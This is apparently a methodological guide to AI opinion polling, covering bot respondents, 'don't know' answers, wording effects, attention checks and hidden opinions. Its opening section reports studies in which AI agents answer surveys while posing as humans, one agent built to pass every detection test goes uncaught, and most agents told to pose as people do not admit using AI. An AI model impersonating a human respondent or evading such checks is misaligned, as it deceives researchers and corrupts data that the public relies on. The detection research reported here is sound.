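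For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, then used them on seven online platforms. They published their tests and data.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
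|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These percentages don't measure how many answers were automated, because people at home can also fail by looking up a fact or pasting in text. The in-person group could hardly do either with a researcher present. The samples are also too small to distinguish Prolific's rate of 6.0%, which is 12 people, from the in-person rate.

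Companies that sell panels report much lower figures. Robinson writes in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has found fully autonomous agents in less than 0.1% of its traffic. The company counts only cases it is confident about, whereas Zhang and colleagues count everyone who fails a test, so the two figures for CloudResearch don't directly contradict each other. In *Searching for survey bots*, Gasior (2026) reports that the survey company Conjointly tested 200 Americans from its suppliers' panels who had passed its normal quality checks. At most 2% to 3% might have been bots, and Gasior suspects that most of those were inattentive people.

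Unusual data can also cause false alarms. One group of researchers suggested that odd response times in their Prolific data might be a sign of bots. A critic showed that the pattern was not sufficient evidence, and the researchers conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*.

Cost may be limiting the use of AI agents in online polls. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all five of their tests, and it was never caught. The designer did not try to beat one of the tests, Google's reCAPTCHA, in order to avoid violating web browsers' terms and conditions. But the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Gordon argues that fraud is profitable only on a large scale, and that panels can prevent fraud on that scale by limiting accounts and surveys.

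That protects a poll against people who want the payment, but much less against someone who wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, 52 false answers would cost $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts. Agents are also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) completed surveys with three freely available models on their own computer, paying only for electricity.

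### Careless and dishonest people

Most worthless answers still seem to come from people. In the Prolific-funded study, differences in human data quality between platform types were several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using AI to help them answer.

Careless answers can make rare opinions look much more common than they are. Suppose 4% of the public want no rules on AI, and a tenth of respondents tick yes or no at random. The poll would show 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%, more than double the true share.

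Some people also lie about who they are to qualify for a paid survey. In Conjointly's test, 13 of the 16 most suspicious respondents were recorded as women, compared with about half of the others. Gasior thinks this could reflect an organised attempt to fill a quota. Such false claims may help explain why Pew's opt-in samples were least accurate for young and Hispanic adults.

Other respondents are real people who let a chatbot write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have been using AI, but when a poll asks people to explain what worries them about AI, a chatbot may have written some of the explanations.

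### What automated answers would do to a poll on AI

No published study appears to have measured how far automated answers change the results of a poll on AI policy. The possible error is simple to calculate:

error = *q* × (*a* − *h*)

Automated answers shift a poll's result by their share of all answers multiplied by the difference between their level of support and that of the people who answered. If 60% of the people want stricter AI rules but only 40% of the automated answers favour them, the poll will understate people's support by 0.8 percentage points when 4% of answers are automated, and by 4 points when 20% are.

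The nearest evidence on which way the error runs comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The suspicious responses, whether from agents or from people using AI, made the sample look more accepting of AI. The gap may be smaller on questions about regulation or jobs, because this question was about the behaviour the tests were designed to detect.

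There is some reason to expect an error in the same direction on other questions, though this is an inference rather than a finding. Someone who sends an agent to take a survey is probably comfortable with AI, and people who refuse to use AI will not send one. The agent's answers depend on how its model portrays the person it is playing, and they could be more or less favourable to AI than the real public's. Deliberate interference could push a result either way, since both AI companies and their opponents would benefit from a poll that supported their position. None of the studies described here found a case of deliberate interference.

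In polls that test arguments about AI, automated answers could also make a message look more persuasive than it is. Westwood had his agent take part in an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country if it is not a democracy. The agent usually guessed what the researchers expected to find, and the effect in its answers was 22 points larger than among the people in the original study. In a second experiment, on welfare, the effect was only 3 points larger.

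Rilla and colleagues ran nine agents through a survey about AI and compared the answers with those of 3,242 people on Prolific. Ratings of trust in AI and frequency of use did not reliably separate the agents from the people, but written answers did. Part of that contrast arises because the researchers turned each piece of text into 1,024 numbers and each rating into one, and their distance measure tends to grow with how many numbers it compares.

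A difference between groups is easier to find than a single false respondent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. A poll on AI should still include at least one open question, because tick-boxes alone provide no text to examine.

### What to ask of a panel

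**Recruitment by postal address** gives the strongest protection. The pollster chooses the household, so nobody can create many accounts to get invited. Westwood thinks samples drawn from addresses or random telephone numbers are probably immune. A panel member could still pass the questionnaire to a chatbot, but each member can spoil only one response.

Identity checks make it harder to open fake accounts on an opt-in panel. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show government identification and a matching selfie. Verasight asks for a verified mobile number and compares members' details with public records such as the voter file. These descriptions come from the companies' own advertising. The checks establish who holds an account, but the account holder may not be the one who answers a particular survey.

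Identity checks can create selection bias. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry may refuse to prove who they are. In a poll on AI, people who distrust technology companies might also refuse to upload a photograph of their face, which would leave a sample more favourable to AI. Nobody seems to have tested this, so poll buyers should ask how many applicants drop out at the identity check.

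**Limits on repeat entry** include one account per person, a link that works only once and a cap on surveys per week. Westwood suggests asking how many surveys each respondent has completed in the past 1, 7 and 30 days. A link shared online usually has no such limits. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an openly advertised survey that collected 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had produced most of them.

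Pollsters who use **tests within the survey** to catch AI agents need to know how often those tests flag real people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, and the tests catch all 10 but also flag 2.4% of the people. The pollster would remove 10 agents and about 24 people. Westwood warns that difficult tests tend to remove less educated people and non-native speakers, so the pollster should publish the result with and without the suspicious responses. Asking respondents directly about AI use also helps. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys that were not meant for them. But when Rilla and colleagues told their agents to pose as people, only one of the nine regularly admitted to using AI.

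**Comparing the results with a probability sample** can reveal errors that the other checks miss. The buyer repeats a few questions from a recent probability poll, with the same wording, and compares the answers with that poll's results before and after removing suspicious responses. If removing them nearly closes the gap, as it did for MTurk when Zhang and colleagues compared it with their in-person group, those responses probably caused it. If the gap remains, the cause may be who joins the panel, or agents that passed every test.

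## Wording the questions and counting people who give no opinion

A pollster can draw a good sample, keep out automated answers and still fail to learn what some respondents think. Some say "don't know", some skip a question, and some pick an answer to a question they don't understand. Published percentages often leave out the first two groups but include the third, whose answers look like everyone else's.

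Polls record missing opinions in different ways. The World Values Survey offers "not heard of AI" as an answer to its question on AI, with separate codes for "don't know" and for no answer. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of that question, keeps them apart because someone who answers "don't know" may well have heard of AI. Pew Research Center, by contrast, combines "don't know" answers given by phone with questions left unanswered online, according to *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the questionnaire for its February poll on AI. The Angus Reid Institute's *AI questionnaire* (2025) ended the interview for anyone who had never heard of AI, so the later results describe only people who had.

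### Who gives no opinion

*A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance* (Binst, Bircan and Smets, 2025) examines "don't know" answers in the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. The 2019 data cover 27,382 randomly sampled people aged 15 and over, about 1,000 per country.

| Question (2019) | "Don't know" |
|---|---|
| Should you be told when a service or app uses AI? | 7.0% |
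| What can AI best be used for? | 7.7% |
| What worries you about AI? | 9.1% |
| How can we ensure that AI is developed ethically? | 11.9% |

The most abstract question got the most "don't know" answers, as Binst and colleagues had predicted, but four questions are too few to test the prediction well. Respondents could also answer "none of the above" or "other", so they could reject the listed answers without choosing "don't know".

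Binst and colleagues then modelled each person's chance of answering "don't know" to the ethics question. The chance was 1.58% for the reference group, which was male professionals aged 25 to 34 who had stayed in education past the age of 20 and almost never struggled to pay their bills. It was higher for people who differed from this group in only one way: 6.90% for farmers or fishermen, 3.94% for people aged 75 or over, 3.57% for people who had left education by 16, and 2.20% for women.

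The gaps become much larger when one person has several of these traits, because the model multiplies the odds. The reference group's odds are 0.0161. Being retired multiplies them by 4.38, leaving education by 16 by 2.30, being 75 or over by 2.54, and being a woman by 1.40. A retired woman of 75 who left school at 16 therefore has odds of 0.58, or a chance of about 37%. This assumes that each trait has the same effect whatever the others are.

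A second analysis covered 27,765 people who were asked different questions in 2021, about AI's effect on daily life and on jobs. Older people, women and people with less education were again more likely to say "don't know", while occupation mattered less.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, but many people still give no opinion. YouGov (2026) put these questions to 1,099 Americans around 1 April:

| "Not sure" (2026) | All | Men | Women | No degree | Degree |
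|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on society be positive or negative? | 8% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Should AI be more or less regulated? | 11% | 8% | 13% | 12% | 8% |
| Should the federal government block state AI laws? | 30% | 23% | 37% | 34% | 23% |

The gaps by sex and education resemble the European ones, but the age gap does not always appear. When asked about state laws, 33% of adults under 30 were unsure, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over.

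Binst and colleagues found that "don't know" rates on the 2019 ethics question were higher in EU member states with more income inequality. The 2021 survey gave no convincing evidence of this link.

### Status or knowledge

Binst and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. People of high status live among others who expect them to have opinions and listen when they speak. They come to feel entitled to an opinion, so they inform themselves and answer survey questions. People of lower status get less encouragement and have less power to act on what they think, and many conclude that such questions are not for them.

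A simpler explanation is that people who say "don't know" know less about AI. Binst and colleagues regard knowledge as part of the same cycle, since people who feel entitled to an opinion have more reason to learn about the subject.

Their results fit both accounts. When they added measures of perceived social class, internet use, and whether people felt that they understood the world and that their voice counted, the odds of "don't know" among farmers and fishermen fell from 4.6 to 3.3 times those of professionals. People who considered themselves working class were more likely to give no opinion than those who considered themselves upper class, even with the same education and occupation, which supports Bourdieu's account. But people who never used the internet and, in 2021, people who found science too complicated were also more likely to give no opinion, which fits a lack of knowledge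 equally well. The models include no test of what people knew about AI, so they cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

People who answered "don't know" to the added questions were also especially likely to answer that way on the AI questions, so part of the pattern may be a general habit of saying "don't know".

The right remedy depends on why people answer "don't know". Plainer wording might be enough for someone who does not understand the question, while someone who feels unqualified may need to hear that the survey is not a test. Binst and colleagues recommend looking for unequal "don't know" rates in a pilot study, then rewording the questions, adding explanations or using focus groups. Explanations can change people's opinions, so a pollster who uses them should publish them with the results.

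### What happens when analysts delete "don't know"

Researchers often treat "don't know" as missing data and delete it. Binst and colleagues cite an analysis of attitudes to AI and robots whose sample shrank from 27,901 people to 16,672, a loss of 40%. An analysis that drops everyone who missed any question can lose this many people even if few miss each one. For example, if 5% of people don't answer each of ten questions, and missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another, about 60% of the sample remains (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

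Leaving out people who are unsure can also turn a minority into a majority. In YouGov's April poll, 31% supported letting the federal government block state AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure (rounding brings the total to 101%). Without the unsure, opposition becomes 40 ÷ (31 + 40) = 56%. A reporter could accurately write that 56% of those with an opinion oppose the idea, but not that most Americans do. Depending on which side the unsure people eventually took, opposition among all adults could end up anywhere from 40% to 70%.

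Deleting unsure answers also changes whose opinions count. If women make up half the sample, they supply only 45% of the remaining answers, because more of them were unsure. Among people with an opinion, about 60% of women and 53% of men were opposed. Weighting women back up to half of the total would raise opposition by less than half a percentage point, so here the smaller denominator matters far more than the changed mix. The mix would matter more on a question where the groups disagreed more. Reweighting also assumes that unsure women lean the same way as women who answered, which nobody has checked.

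In surveys on AI regulation, leaving out people who say "don't know" may make the public look less cautious than it is. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between proposed rules. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. If people who say "don't know" resemble others of their class who answer, leaving them out slightly understates the public's preference for safety.

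### Opinions invented on the spot

Removing the "don't know" option keeps more people in the results but creates the opposite error, because people without an opinion may pick an answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training AI models with human ratings, summarises the evidence from earlier survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their answers at other times. Well-informed people can also lack a stable opinion on a question they have never considered.

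If people without an opinion guess evenly between two answers, they pull the result towards 50%, just as careless answers do. If 20% of respondents guess this way and 70% of the rest support an AI rule, measured support is 66% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). With a "not sure" option, the same public would divide into 56% in favour, 24% against and 20% unsure. Guesses may also be uneven, for instance if the wording suggests an answer.

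Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the effect of offering a "don't know" option in questions about eight American political issues, none of them AI. They randomly divided 4,810 people into a group that saw the option and a group that could only support, oppose or skip. More people gave no opinion when they saw the option, especially those who knew little about politics. Those who still gave an opinion were more confident in it. But the option changed the balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three points. It changed the gaps between social groups more when the issue was unfamiliar. One participant, who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax and then had to choose a side, told the researchers to consider the second answer "forced and therefore invalid".

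The case against offering a "don't know" option comes from a 2002 study by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, based on interviews from around 1990. They found that the option encouraged people to avoid the effort of answering, which reduced the number of answers without improving the rest. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that this can happen, particularly on familiar issues where people already have views. Many questions about AI rules are unfamiliar, judging by the 30% who were unsure about state laws, so pollsters should probably offer "not sure" on them. They have less reason to offer it when asking whether AI worries people. Some respondents may also use the option to hide an unpopular view, which the next section covers.

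People with no opinion may also choose a middle answer. In a survey about China, Pew Research Center offered "not sure" to half of its Australian sample. The share who rated Chinese entertainment as "average" was 40% without the option and 27% with it, with few notable differences in the other answers. About a third of the "average" ratings given without the option therefore seem to have come from people with no view. On other questions in the experiment, the option generally made little difference to how countries ranked against each other. In an AI poll without a "not sure" option, some of the people who answer "neither positive nor negative" may have no opinion.

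### Which AI, and whose life

People give more negative answers about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In YouGov's April poll, 46% expected negative effects on society but only 28% expected them in their own lives, while 31% expected positive effects in each. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI* found a similar gap among 403 Americans in October 2025. In that survey, 55% were highly concerned about society and 35% about their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society.

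When a question does not specify whether it is about effects on individuals or on society, respondents decide for themselves which to consider. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, asked 500 Americans whether products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered society as well, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Thinking about society may not have caused the lower approval, since people who already distrust AI may be more likely to think of its wider effects.

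An Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on AI, with 42% seeing more benefits and 41% more drawbacks. YouGov (2025) adapted the Ipsos question to ask specifically about society and let people also answer that the two were about equal or that they did not know. In that poll, 25% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, 36% said the reverse, 20% said they were about equal and 19% did not know. An official could quote either poll as evidence of what Americans think about AI's benefits.

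It is hard to tell how much of the difference between two polls comes from wording. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas a Monmouth University poll earlier that year had found 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. But Rethink Priorities also let people choose from more degrees of good and harm, and it used a different sample. The two polls' results differed even on a very similarly worded question about creating a federal regulator for AI, which 70% favoured in one and 55% in the other. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to randomly assign respondents in the same survey to different versions of the question.

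Naming the technology leaves respondents less to guess about what a question covers. In the introduction to the *AI Trends Wave3 Survey*, participants read that "AI" means systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. An open-ended follow-up question can show what people had in mind, but some groups skip such questions more than others, according to Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*.

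### Attention checks

Some people answer without reading carefully. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg gave 14,239 members of an opt-in panel an unusually demanding attention check. The question appeared to be about news sources, but the instructions were to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of eleven options. About 61% passed, with rates ranging from 47% in India to 72% in South Africa.

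In the main experiment, people compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg kept only the 8,631 people who had passed, and if anything, the preferences became slightly stronger.

This suggests most people who failed were still paying some attention to the proposals. If they had all chosen at random, the gap between safety and innovation would have been zero among them and about 20 points among those who passed (12 ÷ 0.61).

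The experiment was also unusually resistant to careless answers. The researchers varied the proposals at random, so respondents who chose carelessly could make a preference look weaker but could not create one. Careless answers can, however, inflate a single percentage, such as the share who want no rules on AI. Excluding everyone who failed the attention checks would have affected countries unevenly, removing more than half of the Indian sample but less than a third of the South African one.

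### Checklist for a published AI question

1. Find the full question and every answer option. Pew publishes its questionnaires; if a press release gives only percentages, ask for the wording.
2. Check whom the percentages describe. The pollster may have screened out people who had not heard of AI, or deleted "don't know" answers.
3. Recalculate the headline figure as a share of everyone asked, and see whether a majority is still a majority.
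4. Look for a "not sure" option. Without one, a near-even split or a large middle group on a technical question may consist partly of guesses.
5. Compare "not sure" rates by sex, age and education. If they differ widely, the remaining answers overrepresent some groups.
6. Note what the question called AI, and whether it asked about products, society or the respondent's own life.
7. Look for arguments in the question. In 2023 one YouGov version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI research. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, added an opposing view and found somewhat less support for a pause.
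8. Find another poll that worded the question differently. In that case, 58% to 61% supported a pause in YouGov's versions and 51% in Rethink Priorities', so supporters outnumbered opponents in all of them, but only some showed a clear majority.
9. Ask how many people failed the attention checks, and what the result was with and without them.

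## Testing whether people hide their views on AI

Poll results alone don't show whether respondents hid their real opinions, so a pollster who suspects concealment has to test for it.

### The spiral of silence

The best-known explanation for such concealment is the spiral of silence, which the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out in 1974. It has four steps:

1. People fear isolation. Noelle-Neumann relied on experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which some people gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had given it.
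2. They therefore watch which opinions are common and which are gaining ground, in conversation and in the news.
3. Those who think most people agree with them speak up, and those who feel outnumbered keep quiet.
4. Everyone then hears more from one side and adjusts their idea of what is popular, so the next round is more lopsided.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 people are concerned about AI, but everyone believes that few are. If 30% of the concerned speak (18 people) and 70% of the other 40 do (28 people), the concerned are 18 of the 46 people heard, or 39%. If seeing this leads more of the concerned to keep quiet, and the speaking rates move to 20% for the concerned and 80% for the others, the concerned become 12 of the 44 people heard, or 27%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

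An analyst who knew the share of each side that speaks up could calculate each side's true size by dividing its number of speakers by that share (18 ÷ 0.3 = 60 and 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40), but in practice these shares are unknown.

### How strong the effect is

In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled 17 surveys and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. A larger meta-analysis, *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), covered 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. The correlation was no weaker online than offline, and it was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which are those people encounter in their own lives.

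The table converts these correlations into speaking rates, which are easier to judge. It uses the same 60% who are concerned about AI, and assumes that about half of all people speak and that everyone wrongly believes concerned people are in the minority.

| Correlation | Concerned people who speak | Others who speak | Apparent share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 45% | 55% | 55% |
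| 0.34 | 33% | 67% | 42% |

At the average effect, silence makes a majority look smaller, but still a majority. The two sides would sound equally large if 40% of the majority and 60% of the minority spoke up, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. The first worked example assumed a correlation of almost 0.4, which is higher than the strongest result in the meta-analysis. If some of the concerned people correctly believed that they were the majority, the distortion would be smaller in every row.

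The small average is the main objection to the theory. Its defenders can answer that the average mixes situations where people have little to lose with ones where they have a lot to lose. AI is probably an obtrusive issue for someone whose employer has just introduced it, and less so for someone who has only read about it.

Another objection is that some people keep speaking however unpopular their views are. Noelle-Neumann called them the "hard core" and treated them as an exception, but they affect the kind of opposition others hear. Suppose 40 of every 100 people oppose some use of AI. If 10 of them always say so and only 30% of the other 30 do, then 19 opponents are heard, and 10 of those belong to the hard core. An official listening to them would conclude that most opponents are uncompromising, although three-quarters are not.

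It is also unclear whose disagreement people fear. In an online experiment reported in *Polls Versus Commenters* (Nekmat, 2019), people's willingness to speak depended on whether they thought the commenters in a forum agreed with them, but not on whether they thought the wider public did. A national poll showing that most people are worried about AI may therefore do little to help worried employees speak up if their team is enthusiastic about it.

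Researchers studying the spiral of silence have tested whether people withhold their views more often than they have tested whether one side grows quieter over time. Most studies question people only once, so they cannot detect that change. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes questioned the same people three times about unemployment and found support for the theory's claim that expression changes as the perceived climate of opinion changes.

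### Asking whether people would speak up

The simplest test is to describe a situation in which a topic comes up and ask people how willing they would be to join the conversation. *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014), a Pew Research Center study, used this test with 1,801 US adults in 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone and email records. The leak was a suitable topic because the public was divided over it. In one poll, 49% said it served the public interest and 44% said it harmed the public interest.

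Three-quarters of adults were willing to discuss the surveillance programme at a family dinner, 71% at a restaurant with friends, 68% at a community meeting and 66% at work. Among Facebook users, 43% were willing to discuss it on Facebook. The study's best-known comparison, 86% in person and 42% on social media, exaggerates the difference because the 86% includes anyone willing to talk in at least one of the four in-person settings.

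People who thought their colleagues agreed with them had 2.92 times the odds of being willing to speak at work. Hampton and colleagues describe them as about three times more likely to be willing, which treats odds as probabilities. If half of the people who did not sense agreement were willing to speak, 74% of those who sensed it would be. At those rates, if 60% of a workforce were concerned about AI and felt alone in that view, and the other 40% felt supported, about equal numbers from each group would be willing to speak.

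Few employed people in the study felt outnumbered by their colleagues. Although the country was split, 64% thought their colleagues at least somewhat agreed with them, 18% thought they disagreed and 19% did not know. Some of the 64% probably worked among like-minded people, and others assumed agreement. People who assume they have support have no reason to fall silent, so false consensus may limit the spiral of silence.

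Asking people about an imagined conversation has two weaknesses. First, they may not behave as they predict. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* found that the size of the effect did not depend on a study's design or measures, which is reassuring but does not prove that hypothetical answers measure it accurately. Second, knowledge, interest and strong feelings also made people in the Pew study more willing to talk, and confident people may be more likely to assume that others agree.

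A pollster can deal with the second weakness by assigning the audience at random, which the Reddit study described earlier did not do. All respondents read that colleagues are discussing over lunch whether their employer should use more AI. Half are told that most of the colleagues are in favor, and the other half are told that most are against it. Respondents then say how willing they would be to give their own view. If critics of AI are less willing to speak when most colleagues are in favor than when most are against it, the audience caused the difference.

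### Measuring who tends to keep quiet

People differ in how easily they are silenced, and in 2005 Andrew Hayes, Carroll Glynn and James Shanahan published a questionnaire to measure this. Respondents say how far they agree with eight statements, for example that they find it hard to give an opinion when they expect others to disagree. *Willingness to Self-Censor* (Stevens, 2018) describes the questionnaire in detail.

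The three researchers started with 21 statements and discarded those that hardly anyone disagreed with or that did not fit well with the rest. They then tested the final eight on students at two universities, on 531 adults in Ohio and on 726 people from across the United States. High scorers were shyer, more afraid of others' disapproval and lower in self-esteem, but the scale measured something distinct from each of these traits.

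The score describes a person's general tendency, so it cannot show on its own that anyone is hiding a view on AI. Stevens points out that a high scorer may still speak out on a subject they care about. The scale is more useful when a pollster randomly assigns people to either an interviewer or a private online form. If answers about AI differ between the two formats, and differ most among high scorers, concealment is the likely reason. Simply comparing high and low scorers would provide weaker evidence, since the two groups may hold different opinions about AI for other reasons.

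Americans appear to have become more reluctant to speak their minds in general. MTSU's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* reports that the share who did not feel free to express themselves was three to four times as high as in the McCarthy era of the 1950s. Gibson (2025) describes "stark and changing" differences between races and generations in how free Americans feel to talk about politics. Neither source covers AI, but if the same groups hold back on AI, their opinions will be missing especially from meetings and comment sections.

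### Asking people to guess what others think

People may keep quiet about their views on AI because they underestimate how many others share them. A pollster can check for this misperception, called pluralistic ignorance, by asking respondents for their own view and for a guess at the percentage of others who share it.

Climate change is the best comparison, although the results may not carry over to AI. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% of people worldwide are willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people guess that only 43% are. The figures come from a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that between 80%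 and 90% of the 6,119 Americans surveyed underestimated support for major climate policies.

People who have no idea what others think tend to guess near the middle, which can explain part of this kind of error without any social cause. In surveys across many countries, people underestimated approval of affirmative action where most of the country approved and overestimated it where most did not. Guessing near the middle cannot explain the whole climate result, because the average guess was 43%, below half, when the true figure was a clear majority.

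The closest evidence on AI suggests that people hide approval. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people were about AI, which made them less inclined to adopt it. If the public makes the same mistake, people who like AI are the ones with a reason to stay quiet, the reverse of the worked example above. But the samples were small, and the research was about using AI rather than regulating it. People could like a tool and still want strict rules for the companies that make it.

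A wrong guess also doesn't prove that anyone is hiding their views. People might underestimate approval of AI because news reports concentrate on its dangers, even if everyone they know speaks freely. Wrong guesses show that a condition for the spiral of silence exists, but a pollster needs one of the other tests to find out whether people respond by falling silent.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, a registered study in the Philippines, uses a standard design. One randomly chosen group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

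Suppose a pollster suspects that people are embarrassed to admit they think warnings about AI are exaggerated. A control group of 1,000 people sees four statements about everyday matters and agrees with 2.10 on average. Another 1,000 people see the same four plus a fifth, "Warnings about AI are exaggerated", and agree with 2.35. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the extra 0.25 comes from the fifth statement, and an estimated 25% of people agree with it. The pollster then asks the control group directly, and 15% agree. The difference suggests that 10% of the public hides this opinion.

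The margin of error is large. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, then:

margin = 1.96 × √(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) = 0.088

The list estimate is therefore 25%, give or take about 9 percentage points. The direct question has a margin of error of about 2 points. The 10-point difference between the two results has a margin of about 9 points, so the true amount of concealment could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. Reducing the margin on the list estimate to 3 points would take about 17,000 respondents, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary question.

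A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same number of respondents. Each group sees two lists, and the sensitive statement appears in the first list for one group and in the second for the other. Averaging the two estimates would cut the margin of error in this example from 9 points to about 6, if answers to the two lists are unrelated. Researchers in Chile used this design and found that people understated their discomfort with gay colleagues by 15 to 23 points when asked directly. A gap that large would show up in a sample of ordinary size, but a smaller one might not.

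The method works only if the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the harmless ones and people report the total truthfully. *Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out both assumptions before applying the method to language models instead of people. According to *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), a list with too few harmless statements gives no protection to someone who agrees with everything on it, while people lose track of a list with too many.

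Strong feelings can violate the first assumption. *A Scent of Strategy*, by Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, reports a Spanish experiment on anti-immigrant sentiment in which left-leaning people reported fewer statements on average when the list included the sensitive one. Taken literally, this result means that a negative share of them were hostile to immigrants. The researchers think some may have lowered their total by more than one to distance themselves from the statement. Committed opponents of AI might do the same with a statement that praises it.

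A list experiment can give a higher figure than a direct question without being more accurate, because careless answers inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random average 2 on the control group's list of four statements and 2.5 on the list of five that includes the sensitive statement. If a tenth of respondents do this, they add 5 percentage points to the estimate even if nobody agrees with the sensitive statement. Researchers can guard against this by giving the control group a fifth statement that is certainly false, so that both lists have the same length. In studies where researchers knew the truth about each respondent, list experiments were sometimes no more accurate than direct questions, and the odd format made some people more wary.

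An alternative is an endorsement experiment, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. Everyone rates the same policy, but some people first read that a certain person or group supports it. The difference between the two groups' ratings reflects what people think of the supporter, without anyone having to judge the supporter openly. A pollster could name an AI company as the supporter to measure hostility or admiration that people might not admit to.

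### Direct evidence on AI

Very little research has tested whether people hide their views on AI. No published study appears to have tested the spiral of silence on attitudes to AI in a representative sample, or to have used a list experiment to measure views on AI policy. Studies of the theory have covered at least one other technology, agricultural biotechnology, according to Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*.

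The most relevant experiment predates ChatGPT. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) gave people in several countries 15 scenarios in which a car could not avoid a crash and the driver had already chosen whom to hit. Some people read that the driver was human and others that it was an AI, and they rated each decision from one to five stars. The ratings showed no bias against AI. But when asked directly whether it was acceptable to let a driver make such decisions, people were less accepting of AI drivers than of human ones.

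That contrast could arise without any concealment, because someone may think that an AI made the right choice in one crash and still object to giving machines the power to choose. A second comparison, between three versions of the direct question, is more informative. Some people received a plain version, some had to set aside society's opinion and give only their own, and others had to say what society thinks. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko found that people who received the plain version gave weight to what they believed society wanted, which therefore accounted for part of the aversion to AI in their answers.

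Even this may not be self-censorship, since a person asked what is "acceptable" may reasonably consider what others would accept. In early trials, however, some participants told the researchers they had answered a few of the crash scenarios untruthfully because they feared someone was monitoring them.

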